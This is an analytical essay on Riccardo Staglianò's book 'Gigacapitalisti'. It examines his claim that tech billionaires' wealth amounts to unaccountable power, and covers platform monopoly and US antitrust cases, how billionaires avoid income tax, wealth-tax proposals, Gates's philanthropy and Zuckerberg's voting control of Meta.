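# Riccardo Staglianò's "Gigacapitalisti": tech billionaires and concentrated power

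## The book, its author and the claim that extreme wealth is power

*Gigacapitalisti* is a short polemical book by the Italian journalist Riccardo Staglianò about the men behind the largest American technology companies. Einaudi published it in 2022. Staglianò argues that a handful of entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, have grown so rich that their wealth amounts to political power, though nobody elected them.

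Staglianò, born in Viareggio in 1968, is a correspondent for *Il Venerdì di Repubblica*, the Friday magazine of the newspaper *La Repubblica*. Earlier he worked from New York for the monthly *Reset* and for *Corriere della Sera*. He lectured on new media at the Third University of Rome from 2000 to 2010, according to his speaker biography for the Festival dell'Economia. He published an unauthorised biography of Bill Gates in 2000. He then wrote three books for Einaudi, about automation (*Al posto tuo*, 2016), gig work, which he thinks makes everyone poorer (*Lavoretti*, 2018), and what Airbnb does to cities (*L'affittacamere del mondo*, 2020). After looking at technology from the perspective of workers and residents in those books, he turns to its owners in *Gigacapitalisti*.

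What follows is based on two short texts that summarise the argument. One is the prologue to Staglianò's next book, *Hanno vinto i ricchi* ("The rich have won", 2024), which Einaudi has put online. The other is the programme note for *Digital sultans*, a talk he gave at the Festival della Mente in 2022, the year *Gigacapitalisti* appeared. In the prologue, Staglianò recalls denouncing an "obscene concentration of wealth, and therefore of power" in a small brotherhood of technology entrepreneurs. He also recalls describing how these people function, including psychologically, and finding it worrying.

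Staglianò uses "gigacapitalist" to mean a technology entrepreneur whose fortune rivals the resources of a state. He sets no dollar threshold, and the term excludes people who are merely very rich, such as Giovanni Ferrero, whose company makes Nutella and who regularly heads the list of Italian billionaires.

### The argument in premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs roughly like this:

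1. A few technology entrepreneurs hold private fortunes without precedent.
2. Someone with a fortune of that size can take decisions that affect millions of people.
3. Those decisions escape accountability: the people affected cannot demand reasons for them, and cannot overrule or remove whoever took them.
4. Power ought to come with a matching responsibility.
5. So society must either reduce the power of these entrepreneurs or make them answer for it.

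The demand for balance between power and responsibility comes almost word for word from the Festival della Mente note, which ends with a call to rise up against "Western oligarchs" before it is too late.

Whether the fortunes are unprecedented depends on how they are measured. *The Unbearable Hubris of Musk and the Billionaire Tech Bros*, an essay written when Musk was worth $231 billion, put John D. Rockefeller's fortune at $336 billion after adjusting for inflation and Andrew Carnegie's at $309 billion. On those figures, the fortunes were not unprecedented when Staglianò wrote *Gigacapitalisti*, but Musk's has been since late 2024, when it passed both sums. Staglianò prefers to measure a fortune by the number of average incomes it would cover. In *Tassare i milionari* ("Taxing the millionaires"), Staglianò (2026) estimates that Ferrero is worth about 700,000 average Italian incomes today,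 while Marcus Licinius Crassus, the richest man in Rome in the first century BC, was worth 526,000 average incomes of his time. The gap is about a third, but it is hard to conclude much from it because estimates of Roman incomes rest on thin evidence.

The argument does not need this premise. If great wealth brings unaccountable power, it did so in Rockefeller's day too, and that precedent does not make such power less worrying. The word "therefore" in the prologue matters far more to the argument, because it links wealth to power in one step when three different things are involved.

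Wealth is the market value of what a person owns. Market power is a firm's ability to set its prices or terms without losing its customers to a rival. Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people, such as what the law is or whom a state arms. At a large platform company, market power may well be the main source of the founder's wealth, which may then pay for political influence. But each can exist without the others. An heir to a broad portfolio of shares is rich but may not control any company. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003, and the state then dismantled his oil company.

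That case makes "oligarch" an awkward term, though other critics of the technology industry also use it. In *Benvenuti nel tecnocapitalismo*, Lanzetta interviewed the economist Loretta Napoleoni, who likens the American entrepreneurs to Russia's oligarchs. She argues that the Russians plundered the infrastructure and resources of the former Soviet Union, while the Americans collected people's personal data and sold it. The comparison holds for the speed and scale of the enrichment but is weaker on power, since the Russian fortunes turned out to depend on the government's goodwill.

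Staglianò's Roman example raises the same difficulty. By his measure Ferrero, whose company makes chocolate spread, is richer than Crassus. Yet Crassus commanded armies and dominated the Roman republic with Caesar and Pompey, and Ferrero has no comparable power. If power simply followed from wealth, Ferrero should be the more powerful of the two.

The argument needs to show how money turns into power, and another of Staglianò's historical cases does this. He quotes Guido Alfani, an economic historian at Bocconi University, who tells how Florence recalled the banker Cosimo de' Medici from exile to settle the city's debts. Alfani says that Cosimo in effect bought the city. Florence needed money that only a very rich man could supply, so Cosimo could set his terms. Staglianò draws a different lesson, that the rich of the fifteenth century knew they were the public's rescuers of last resort and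 today's rich have forgotten it. But such a rescuer is accountable to nobody, and in Florence he became the ruler. If "responsibility" in the fourth premise means generosity in a crisis, Cosimo satisfied it, but the complaint about unelected power still applies. The argument works better with a stricter definition, that people are responsible only if others can overrule them.

Staglianò does use that stricter sense when he discusses Musk's decision to supply Starlink satellites to Ukraine, which he considers right in substance and wrong in method. He objects to Musk being the one who decided. The same objection would apply to a calm and public-spirited billionaire, so the psychological portraits in *Gigacapitalisti* are something of a distraction. They may lead readers to think that the problem is Musk's temperament and that improving it would be the remedy.

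### Fortunes against countries, users against citizens

Much of the book's case reached its public through comparisons of size. The Festival della Mente note describes the gigacapitalists as "worthier than entire countries" but gives no unit. The usual unit is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Napoleoni also speaks of fortunes almost equal to the GDP of whole countries. More recently, *Nel mondo poco più di 3.000 ricchi possiedono otto volte il Pil* (2026), L'Indipendente's report on figures from the charity Oxfam, puts the wealth of the world's more than 3,000 billionaires at over $18 trillion, or eight times Italy's GDP.

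Comparing a fortune with GDP is flawed because a fortune is a stock, accumulated up to a given day, while GDP is a flow, measured over a year. It is like comparing one person's house with another's salary. Private wealth in rich countries is normally several times annual GDP, so Italians' combined wealth is also several times Italy's GDP.

It is fairer to compare Italy's GDP, which measures a year's output, with the billionaires' yearly gain in wealth. According to Oxfam, their wealth grew by 81% in five years. If it now stands at $18 trillion, it began at just under $10 trillion and grew by about $8 trillion, or $1.6 trillion a year. Since $18 trillion is eight times Italy's GDP, that GDP is about $2.25 trillion, and the billionaires' yearly gain is about seven tenths of it. This still somewhat overstates their gain relative to Italy's output, because the gain includes people who have newly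 joined the list and because most of it is a rise in share prices, which GDP does not count. Even so, seven tenths of the output of a country of nearly sixty million people is a very large yearly gain for about three thousand.

The cruder comparison is right in one respect, since a billionaire can redirect money more easily than a government can. A government controls its budget, not its country's GDP, and pensions, salaries and interest on debt take up most of that budget before ministers choose anything. A billionaire has few such commitments and needs no vote to change course. But most of a technology fortune consists of shares in one company, and an owner who sells a large block pushes down the price and gives up some control of the company. The sum that a gigacapitalist can spend freely is therefore much smaller than the headline figure, though for a single project it can exceed what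 a small state could find.

Some of the comparisons in circulation already use matching units. L'Indipendente also reports Oxfam's finding that twelve people hold more wealth than the poorest half of humanity, though that half owns very little. Staglianò compares two growth rates in Italy, where the billionaires on the bank UBS's list grew by 10% in one year, twenty times the country's estimated GDP growth. One good year on the stock market can produce a ratio like that, so it would take data from more years to show that the rich are steadily getting further ahead.

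The Festival della Mente note also compares Facebook to a nation. According to the note, its population would equal those of China and India combined, and Zuckerberg, its founder, need only confer with his board of directors, whereas a head of government would face a parliament. The populations roughly matched in 2022, when about 2.9 billion people used Facebook each month and the two countries had about 2.8 billion inhabitants.

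But a state can tax, conscript and imprison the people within its borders, and most of them cannot easily leave. Facebook can do none of this to its users, who may open the application for only five minutes a day, may hold accounts with its competitors, and can close their account at any time. They also remain citizens of countries whose parliaments can legislate over Facebook. The choice of countries is also odd, because a very large population does not make rulers accountable. Unlike India's voters, China's cannot dismiss their government, so half of the imagined population lives under rulers who are no easier to remove than Zuckerberg.

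In *Technofeudalism*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, goes further than Staglianò and treats users as close to actual subjects. He argues that capitalism has died and that a few technology entrepreneurs killed it. According to L'Indipendente's *Tecnofeudalesimo* (2024), a review of the Italian edition, his thesis is that they "privatised" the web and so extended their reach into the lives of all its "citizen-users". That term equates users with citizens, which Varoufakis has to prove. People who can leave a service are customers, and whether they can leave is a question of fact that varies from one service to another.

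People can leave a social network, but they lose touch there with everyone who stays, and the larger the network, the more they lose. To that extent, the comparison with China and India partly holds. When Facebook changes which posts its users see, or what they may write, the change reaches more people than any national law, and those people have no vote on it. The board is a weaker check than the note implies, since Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes and can outvote all the other shareholders together. Courts and regulators can punish the company for breaking the law, but they have much less power over lawful decisions, however many people those affect, and most decisions about what a feed shows are lawful.

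### From the stage to "Hanno vinto i ricchi"

After publication, Staglianò presented *Gigacapitalisti* around Italy, most often as a monologue on stage with about twenty images behind him. The second-to-last image was a chart of how average wages changed in 22 European countries between 1990 and 2020, based on data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He introduced it by remarking that inequality in Italian cities does not yet produce scenes as atrocious as those in the centre of San Francisco.

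| Country | Change in average wages, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | +276% |
| Ireland | +85% |
| Germany | +33% |
| France | +31% |
| Greece | +30% |
| Italy | −2.9% |

Italy was the only country on the chart where wages fell. Staglianò concedes in the Einaudi prologue that the Baltic countries at the top started from a low base. He also reports that Italian wages rose slightly above their 1990 level in 2021 and fell below it again in 2022. The exact figure therefore depends on the final year, and 2020 was the year of the pandemic, but Italy was still last in 2021.

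The chart is weak evidence about gigacapitalists, however. Germans, French and Greeks also buy from Amazon and use Facebook, and their wages rose by about 30%. Something that Italy does not share with those countries must have held its pay down for thirty years. The period also begins before Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, and well before Facebook existed. Showing the chart on stage made the subject relevant to an Italian audience, but a book about American entrepreneurs could not explain why Italian pay lagged.

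Staglianò seems to have seen this, because he wrote another book in response. He says *Hanno vinto i ricchi* grew out of questions he had been asking at the end of the show without result. He wanted to know why the political class, and above all the left, had not studied that chart night and day, and why the workers who lost out had not loudly demanded an explanation. The title echoes the investor Warren Buffett's remark that class war exists and that his own class, the rich, has won it. In the prologue Staglianò promises to look for the main causes of the decline, those most responsible and a way to reverse it. He also criticises Italy's governing majority for blocking a proposed minimum wage, which he thinks would have helped without fixing the underlying weakness.

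Staglianò still stretches sound figures. Citing the economist Valeria Cirillo, he writes that the best-paid tenth of Italians now take 40% of national income, against 28% in the 1980s, and then restates this as a 43% rise in the inequality of real pay. The 43% is the relative increase in that group's share, from 28% to 40%. Inequality across all pay packets could have risen by more or by less. The title of his 2026 book states the remedy he now proposes, and there is now a political opening for it. In November 2026, as the Italian centre-left argued again over a wealth tax, the news site Dagospia ran an extract under the headline *Mai dire "patrimoniale"* (2026), "never say 'wealth tax'".

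## How the fortunes grow: monopoly and tax avoidance

Jeff Bezos launched Amazon as an online bookshop in 1995. Within twenty-five years it sold almost everything, ran enormous warehouses and rented computing power to other companies (Milkman, 2023, *Amazon e il futuro del lavoro nell'economia mondiale*). It bought the Whole Foods supermarkets in 2017. Bezos overtook Bill Gates as the richest man in the world in 2018, and by January 2020 Forbes put his fortune at $115.6 billion, according to the Italian magazine Doppiozero. The fortune came almost entirely from the rising price of his Amazon shares, and he paid little tax on that rise. His salary had long been about $80,000 a year.

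Staglianò writes more about the size of such fortunes than about how they arise. In Einaudi's *Sempre piú disuguali*, the extract that opens *Tassare i milionari*, he quotes Guido Alfani's remark that globalisation multiplied the opportunities to get rich, above all in digital business. His own explanation is that capital has waged total war on workers for forty years. He cites the economist Riccardo Gallo, who found that labour's share of value added in Italy fell by 12 points between 2020 and 2023, while the share going to profits rose by 14%. Staglianò adds that managers took the difference, though profits belong to shareholders. A shift from wages to profits helps owners in general, so it cannot explain why one retailer's founder became so much richer than the founders of other retailers.

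### How a platform becomes dominant

A better explanation is that investors covered Amazon's losses while it grew. The company went public in 1997 and did not make a full-year profit until 2003. Shareholders accepted the losses because they expected Amazon to become much larger, and in the meantime their money paid for low prices and new warehouses. A shop that has to cover its costs every year cannot do the same for long.

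Amazon's lead then became hard to close because of network effects, which make a service more useful to each user as more people use it. Shoppers attracted independent sellers to Amazon's marketplace, and the sellers' goods attracted more shoppers. A new marketplace needs both groups at once, but neither has much reason to join before the other.

Amazon also competes in the marketplace it runs. It sets the fees that other sellers pay and decides whose offer appears in the "Buy Box", the panel with the main purchase button. Doppiozero recounts that during the 2020 lockdowns, Amazon suspended the programme that lets sellers pay to use its delivery network. The sellers had no say in this, although putting food deliveries first was probably sensible.

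A dominant company can also buy firms that might have challenged it. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) cites a congressional count of more than 260 acquisitions by Google between 2001 and 2020. Buying a company does not prove an intent to suppress it, since the buyer may improve the product.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, says Amazon used its control of the marketplace to raise prices across the internet. Suppose a seller needs $70 for a lamp and Amazon's fees are $30. The seller charges $100 on Amazon but could charge $80 on its own website, where selling costs only $10. But if Amazon finds the $80 offer, it removes the seller from the Buy Box, and the seller loses most of its orders. So the seller charges $100 everywhere. People who never shop on Amazon then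 pay a price that covers Amazon's fees, and a rival marketplace with lower fees cannot attract shoppers with lower prices.

Amazon's contracts openly banned cheaper offers elsewhere until 2019, and it has used the Buy Box penalty since 2015, according to the FTC filing that Rhodes (2026) describes in *Price Fixing*. The FTC and the states suing with it estimate that these practices cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, or roughly $80 per household. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust.

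### Low prices as a defence

Shoppers and searchers chose Amazon and Google freely, and both companies can point to what those customers gained. Amazon (2026), replying to a separate lawsuit about advertising, says that it offers the lowest prices across the widest selection, and that deals and coupons saved the average customer over $230 in a year. Vaheesan, of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, grants that Google won the search market by building a better search engine.

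Yet Amazon could be cheaper than every other shop and still be raising prices. If the FTC is right, Amazon's penalty keeps prices high at the other shops. The court therefore needs to compare current prices with those people would pay without the penalty. Nobody can observe those prices, so it will have to rely on economists' estimates. Meanwhile, Knox (2026) reports in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* that sellers complain fees and policies have become worse since the FTC sued.

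Economia e Politica's *I Mostri del Liberismo e Come Combatterli* objects instead that a single company, Amazon, controls a huge share of economic activity, and that Bezos's interests may not match those of the people who depend on it. It leaves the question of abuse to the judges and accepts that another firm might have done the same in Amazon's place. The objection is closer to Staglianò's complaint about unaccountable power, and it applies even when prices are low.

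### The American cases

US courts have decided three large monopoly cases against technology companies. The government proved its case in two, both against Google, and lost the third to Meta, Facebook's parent company. All three of its attempts to break up a company have failed, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying phone makers and others to make it the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. A year after the ruling, Mehta declined to ban the payments, citing the harm a ban would do to the companies that receive them and the new competition from AI. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked the appeals court for a hearing as early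 as 9 December 2026. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

The other Google case concerned the software that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had coerced publishers into using its tool by tying it to an advertising exchange they needed. In September 2026 she refused to make Google sell either the tool or the exchange. She instead limited how far Google may favour itself, which Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* calls "behavioral fixes". Google is appealing.

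Meta won outright in 2025, when Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's case over Instagram and WhatsApp after a trial, but the FTC is now asking an appeals court to revive it, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports. The dispute depends on which companies Meta competes with. The FTC says the market is "personal social networking", meaning services where friends keep in touch. Meta replies that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If most of the feed comes from strangers, Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube for attention. That also weakens the claim that users can't easily leave Facebook because their friends are there, though people may stay for a few contacts whose posts they rarely see.

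Judge John Chun is due to hear the main case against Amazon in Seattle, without a jury, from 29 March 2027, though the parties have disputed whether a parallel case in California should delay it. On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, alleging that it secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Amazon denies this and says the inflation-adjusted price advertisers pay per click stayed flat from 2019 to 2024.

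Courts have ruled that Google has held illegal monopolies, but no court has ruled this of Amazon, the source of Bezos's fortune. Even if the FTC wins its case against Amazon, monopoly would explain only part of that fortune, because much of Amazon's profit comes from cloud computing, where it competes with Microsoft and Google. The Google rulings also show the limits of holding owners accountable through the courts. Judges have ruled against particular practices, years after the fact, and left the owners in control of the same businesses.

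### How a billionaire can owe little income tax

American income tax applies to a gain only when the owner sells the asset. The rule goes back to a 1920 Supreme Court case. Myrtle Macomber had received extra shares in an oil company and argued that she had no income because she had received no money, and the Court agreed. ProPublica's *The Secret IRS Files*, a 2021 investigation based on leaked tax returns, recounts Congressman Cordell Hull's warning that owners could now live off their shares without selling them or paying tax.

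Borrowing makes this possible. If a founder whose shares originally cost almost nothing wants $100 million to spend, and capital gains tax is 20%, the founder has to sell $125 million of shares and pay $25 million in tax. Borrowing the $100 million at 4% costs $4 million a year in interest, and the loan is not taxed because it is not income. If the $125 million of unsold shares rises by 8%, the founder gains $10 million, which more than covers the interest. The main danger is a fall in the share price, since the bank can then demand more collateral.

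The gain may escape income tax for good when the founder dies. US law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at their price on the day the founder died, so they can sell, repay the loan and owe no income tax on the rise in value during the founder's lifetime. The tax scholar Edward McCaffery calls the strategy "buy, borrow, die". A 40% estate tax still applies in principle, but trusts and charitable foundations can greatly reduce it.

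ProPublica has better evidence of such borrowing for Musk than for Bezos. Musk had pledged Tesla shares worth $57.7 billion as collateral for personal loans, though the loans may have been much smaller. Bezos deducted some interest on debts in 2007, but he also reported billions in income in later years, probably because he sold shares. Keeping most of his shares reduced his tax far more than borrowing did.

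| 2014–2018 | Bezos | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in wealth | $99.0 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Reported income | $4.22 billion | $1.52 billion |
| Federal income tax paid | $973 million | $455 million |
| Tax as a share of wealth growth ("true tax rate") | 0.98% | 3.27% |
| Tax as a share of reported income | 23% | 30% |

Bezos's two rates use the same $973 million of tax, but his wealth grew by more than twenty-three times his reported income. He paid 23% of that income in tax, close to the top federal rate on long-term gains, which was 23.8% including a surcharge on investment income. This rate is relevant to whether he broke the rules, because it covers only what the law counts as income. The 0.98% is the tax as a share of the growth in his wealth, so it is more useful for judging whether the rules can restrain a fortune like his.

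The true tax rate has weaknesses. It counts paper gains that a market crash could wipe out, and it ignores tax that Bezos may pay later when he sells. But ProPublica did not just choose a favorable period, since his rate for 2006 to 2018 was 1.1%.

The comparison with ordinary households is less fair. ProPublica calculates that typical Americans of Bezos's age paid $160 in tax for every $100 their wealth grew. But most households spend most of what they earn, so their wealth grows slowly, which makes the ratio high. A family that saved nothing would have an infinite true tax rate. A better comparison is between Bezos's 1% and the 14% of income that the median household paid in federal taxes.

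*Di fronte alle disuguaglianze crescenti, è giusto che i super ricchi paghino* (Tortora and Gabanelli, 2026) cites a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research study that uses a broader measure. The study counts the taxes billionaires' companies pay as well as their personal taxes, and it measures their income by company profits instead of share prices. It put American billionaires' effective tax rate at 24%, against 30% for the whole population and 45% for the well-off. This is probably the best evidence that billionaires pay proportionally less than other people, though the gap is much smaller than the 1% figure suggests.

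### "Did not pay a cent"

The Festival della Mente note of 2022 went further, stating that Bezos and Musk "both did not pay a cent for taxes in the past years". ProPublica's figures do not support this. Bezos paid no federal income tax in 2007 and 2011, and Musk paid none in 2018, but they paid in other years, sometimes a great deal. Bezos paid a total of $1.4 billion from 2006 to 2018.

The years in which Bezos paid no income tax also differ. In 2007 his fortune grew by $3.8 billion while losses and deductions cancelled out his $46 million of income, a good example of what Staglianò objects to. In 2011 his wealth barely changed, so there was little gain to tax, and he reported so little income that he received a $4,000 tax credit for his children.

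Musk paid only $68,000 in tax in 2015 and $65,000 in 2017, which makes the claim easy to believe. But in December 2021, months before the festival, he said he would owe more than $11 billion for that year, after exercising stock options and selling Tesla shares. Even this was only about a twentieth of what he had gained since the start of 2020. Staglianò could have made his point with that fraction, which proof of a large tax payment would not have rebutted.

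In an interview posted on Dailymotion, Bezos has since complained that critics are "picking a villain and pointing fingers", which he says solves nothing. But the pattern extends beyond Bezos, since the 25 richest Americans together had a true tax rate of 3.4%.

### Taxing the millionaires

Gabriel Zucman, the French economist whose proposals now dominate this debate, responded to ProPublica's figures in an Italian interview on the site of the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato (2021), saying that there were at least three ways to solve the problem but that they needed political will. Staglianò takes up Zucman's best-known remedy, a minimum tax, in *Tassare i milionari* (2026). If a very rich person's taxes total less than 2% of their wealth, the state collects the difference. A person with €1 billion who pays €12 million in income tax would owe €8 million more, but would owe nothing extra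 if they already paid €25 million.

A 2% tax on Bezos's January 2020 fortune would have come to $2.3 billion a year. He paid an average of $195 million a year in tax between 2014 and 2018.

Brazil took the idea to the G20 group of large economies in 2024. Staglianò writes that billionaires now pay about 0.38% of their wealth in tax, and that raising this to 2% would bring in $200–250 billion a year from about 3,000 people. He writes that including people worth over $100 million would double the sum, but Zucman estimated in his report to the G20 that this would add $100–140 billion. In their final statement, the G20 leaders endorsed taxing the very rich effectively but did not commit to any rate.

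In the Italian debate, Zucman's tax competes with a proposal from Oxfam. According to Dagospia's heading for Staglianò's extract, Elly Schlein, leader of the opposition Democratic Party, is open to Zucman's version.

| | Zucman's proposal for France | Oxfam's proposal for Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | €100 million | €5.4 million |
| Design | Top-up to 2% of wealth | Progressive annual tax on wealth |
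| People affected | About 1,800 households | About 50,000 people |
| Expected revenue | Up to €20 billion a year | €13 billion a year |

Oxfam's tax covers much smaller fortunes, though at low rates to begin with. In Tortora and Gabanelli's example, a person with €8 million would pay €26,000 a year, which is 1% of the amount above the threshold and a third of 1% of the whole fortune. Zucman's tax exempts such people and targets the group whose tax rates fall below everyone else's. Zucman's proposal fits Staglianò's argument about gigacapitalists better, while Oxfam's is a broader tax on the rich to pay for health and schools.

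Staglianò answers opponents who warn that the rich will leave by pointing to Switzerland and Norway, prosperous countries that have taxed wealth for over a century. They show that a wealth tax need not ruin a country but are weak evidence for a 2% minimum. Swiss cantons charge between 0.2% and nearly 1%, the tax brings in about 4% of revenue, and the country does not tax capital gains. Enrico Rubolino, an economist in Lausanne, tells Staglianò that it makes sense for someone with a lot of shares to live there. Norway's rate is 1.1%, and its tax raises about 1.4% of revenue. The economist Roberto Iacono complains that it burdens the comfortable as heavily as the extremely rich.

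The better reply to the threat of departure is to design the tax so that it still applies to people who leave. Zucman's French version would keep taxing people for five years after they go. California's Billionaire Tax Act, a one-off 5% tax that went on the ballot in November 2026, covered anyone resident on 1 January of that year, so moving later would not help. Such rules may discourage people from leaving, but they might also discourage future founders from settling there. Italy has a stake in this because since 2017 it has attracted wealthy foreigners by letting them pay a flat annual sum on their foreign income. Staglianò calls the country a kind of tax haven for multimillionaires.

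Some fortunes are very hard to value, and ProPublica notes that several countries have abandoned wealth taxes as unworkable. Nobody knows exactly what a family company or a painting is worth until someone buys it. But most gigacapitalists own shares that trade every day, so Bezos would be much easier to assess than Giovanni Ferrero, whose family company is unlisted. The founder of a young company with a high valuation and no profits might struggle to find the cash to pay the tax, though the state could accept shares instead.

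The third common objection is that a wealth tax charges people twice, since they have already paid tax on the income they saved. The objection is fair for a surgeon who saved part of a salary, so it counts more against Oxfam's lower threshold. It hardly applies to Bezos, whose reported income from 2014 to 2018 equalled about 4% of the growth in his wealth, so he had not paid income tax on most of that growth. Zucman's version also deducts the tax a person has already paid.

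Dagospia makes a more practical complaint in its heading, that Italy loses €100 billion a year to tax evasion and should collect that first. The sum is far more than any wealth tax would raise. But catching evaders would not affect people who legally owe little, and a government can pursue evaders and tax wealth at the same time.

France's National Assembly rejected a version of Zucman's tax in 2025, and the idea will probably feature in the next presidential campaign. Even if every country adopted it, the tax would not do what *Gigacapitalisti* demands. Tortora and Gabanelli report that the fortunes of the world's 56,000 richest people grew by an average of 4.9% a year between 1995 and 2025. Raising billionaires' tax from 0.38% to 2% of their wealth would cut growth at that pace to about 3.3%, so a fortune would double in 21 years instead of 14. The tax would do more to reduce a founder's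 control of the company. A founder who sold shares to pay the extra tax would give up more than a quarter of the holding in twenty years, but would still be richer than at the start.

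## Power without office: philanthropy, infrastructure and politics

A gigacapitalist who paid a 2% tax every year would still have a vast fortune to spend and usually a company to run. Staglianò objects to what such people can decide for everyone else. His objection holds to very different degrees for Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who exercise power in different ways.

### Gates and the choice of causes

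Gates is an awkward case for Staglianò, whose prologue on Einaudi's site names Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg but not him. Staglianò quotes Guido Alfani as saying that Cosimo de' Medici, unlike Musk, more than suspected that getting rich was a sin. The Florentines played on that guilt when they needed his money. Gates seems to give without such pressure. In May 2025 he pledged to give away almost all of his fortune by the end of 2045, when his foundation will close. The foundation plans to spend about $200 billion by then, twice what it spent in its first 25 years.

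Critics reply that giving on this scale is a form of power. The Guardian's *How philanthropy benefits the super-rich* (2020) quotes the late German shipping magnate Peter Kramer, who called it "a bad transfer of power" from elected politicians to billionaires.

Part of the complaint about philanthropy is that taxpayers help fund it. Suppose an American dies with $100 million subject to the 40% estate tax. If the children inherit it, the state takes $40 million and they keep $60 million. If it goes to a foundation, the state takes nothing, so taxpayers in effect give up $40 million for causes the donor chose. Staglianò quotes Churchill's view that taxing inheritances was a corrective against a class of idle rich. A bequest to a foundation also keeps the money from idle heirs, but the donor, rather than a parliament, decides who gets it. Income tax relief matters less for the very largest gifts,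 because American law limits it to a share of the donor's yearly income, which is often tiny compared with their fortune.

Nobody votes on the donor's priorities. The Gates Foundation supplied roughly a tenth of the World Health Organization's funding in 2024–25, second only to the US government, and may have become its largest donor when the United States left in January 2026. The foundation has no vote in the World Health Assembly, where each member state has one. But members' fees cover only a small part of the budget, and donors specify how most of the rest is used. The assembly can declare both polio and diabetes priorities, but if donors pay only for polio, the staff will mostly work on polio. The foundation's spending of $200 billion over twenty years would average $10 billion a year, nearly five times the WHO's core budget of about $2.1 billion.

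The Guardian objects that Gates can fixate on polio in places where it is far from the biggest problem. But polio is a poor example of a donor overriding governments, because the World Health Assembly voted in 1988 to eradicate the disease. The virus can return from any district that stops vaccinating, so a place with no cases has to keep vaccinating, partly to protect others. A local council might reasonably prefer to put the effort into malaria, and it makes sense for an assembly of states to settle that conflict.

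The schools that Gates funded in the United States are a better example. The main programme concerned the size of whole schools, although the Guardian describes a fixation on class size. The foundation spent about $2 billion, largely on creating small high schools, and moved on around 2008 because it was disappointed with the results. Some later research was more favourable to small schools. Parents had no vote on whether the experiment started or ended.

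The foundation's health results are much stronger. In 2000 it helped launch Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries and has since helped immunise more than a billion children. Its contribution to the decline of polio is smaller than its supporters sometimes suggest. Cases of wild polio had already fallen from about 350,000 a year in 1988 to under a thousand by 2000, before Gates became a major funder. His money has since paid for the slow, expensive work of reducing cases to dozens a year.

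The Guardian also reports that barely a fifth of the money from big American donors goes to the poor, and that British millionaires gave £1.04 billion to the arts over a decade but only £222 million to relieving poverty. This criticism fits other philanthropists better than Gates. His real influence also has little to do with the conspiracy theories of 2020, when he overtook George Soros as the philanthropist who featured in them most. Hägel (2021), in *Le pouvoir des milliardaires philanthropes dans la politique mondiale*, rightly treats the two separately. Missioni Consolata's *Ricchi e buoni?* (2020) presents an Italian book on whether philanthropy is a solution or merely an effect of inequality. It can be both, since a foundation can save lives with money that a fairer economy might have distributed differently.

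Good results do not answer an objection about accountability, strictly defined, because a patient in Malawi cannot overrule Gates however well he spends. But the patient could not overrule the American government either. In 2025 Musk helped to dismantle USAID, the American aid agency, and Gates accused him of killing the world's poorest children. Unlike American voters, the people who lost their medicines could not punish that decision. Government aid is at least accountable to the taxpayers who fund it, but its recipients are in much the same position as those of private aid.

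The foundation's results are a good reason to choose a remedy that keeps its grants going but gives recipients more say over the money, for example by attaching fewer instructions. Gates's pledge to close the foundation in 2045 would also limit how long his power lasts, but it is only a promise, and it increases his influence until then.

### Zuckerberg's majority

The remark in the Festival della Mente note that Zuckerberg need only confer with his board understates his control. Meta has dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than other investors. Anyone can buy class A shares. Zuckerberg holds nearly all of class B, and the numbers in 2025 were roughly these:

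| | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Portion of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2.2 billion | 1 | 2.2 billion | 39% |
| Class B | 0.34 billion | 10 | 3.4 billion | 61% |

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but casts about 61% of the votes, so he can elect or remove any director. A prime minister with comparable power could appoint and dismiss every member of parliament. Outside shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals for one vote per share, and Zuckerberg has voted them down.

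Selling shares would weaken this control slowly. A class B share normally becomes a class A share when its owner sells it, so for each share Zuckerberg sells, he loses ten votes and the buyer gains one. On the figures above, he could sell about 109 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, before losing his majority. If he sold 2% of his holding every year to pay Zucman's minimum tax, he would sell about a third of it in twenty years and keep his majority for almost all of that time. After twenty years he would still have nearly half the votes, so he would probably still control Meta.

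In 2016 Facebook proposed issuing new shares without voting rights, so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away most of his fortune and still control the company. Investors sued, and he dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify.

The usual defence is that investors knew the terms when they bought, and that a secure founder can pursue projects that take years to pay off. Meta's record partly supports both sides. Its virtual-reality division has lost more than $70 billion since 2021, and shareholders who protested in 2022 could not stop the spending. But the share price, which had fallen by about two thirds that year, later rose to new highs. Shareholders who think Zuckerberg is wasting their money can also sell their shares. Most users of his networks cannot leave as easily, because they cannot take their friendships with them.

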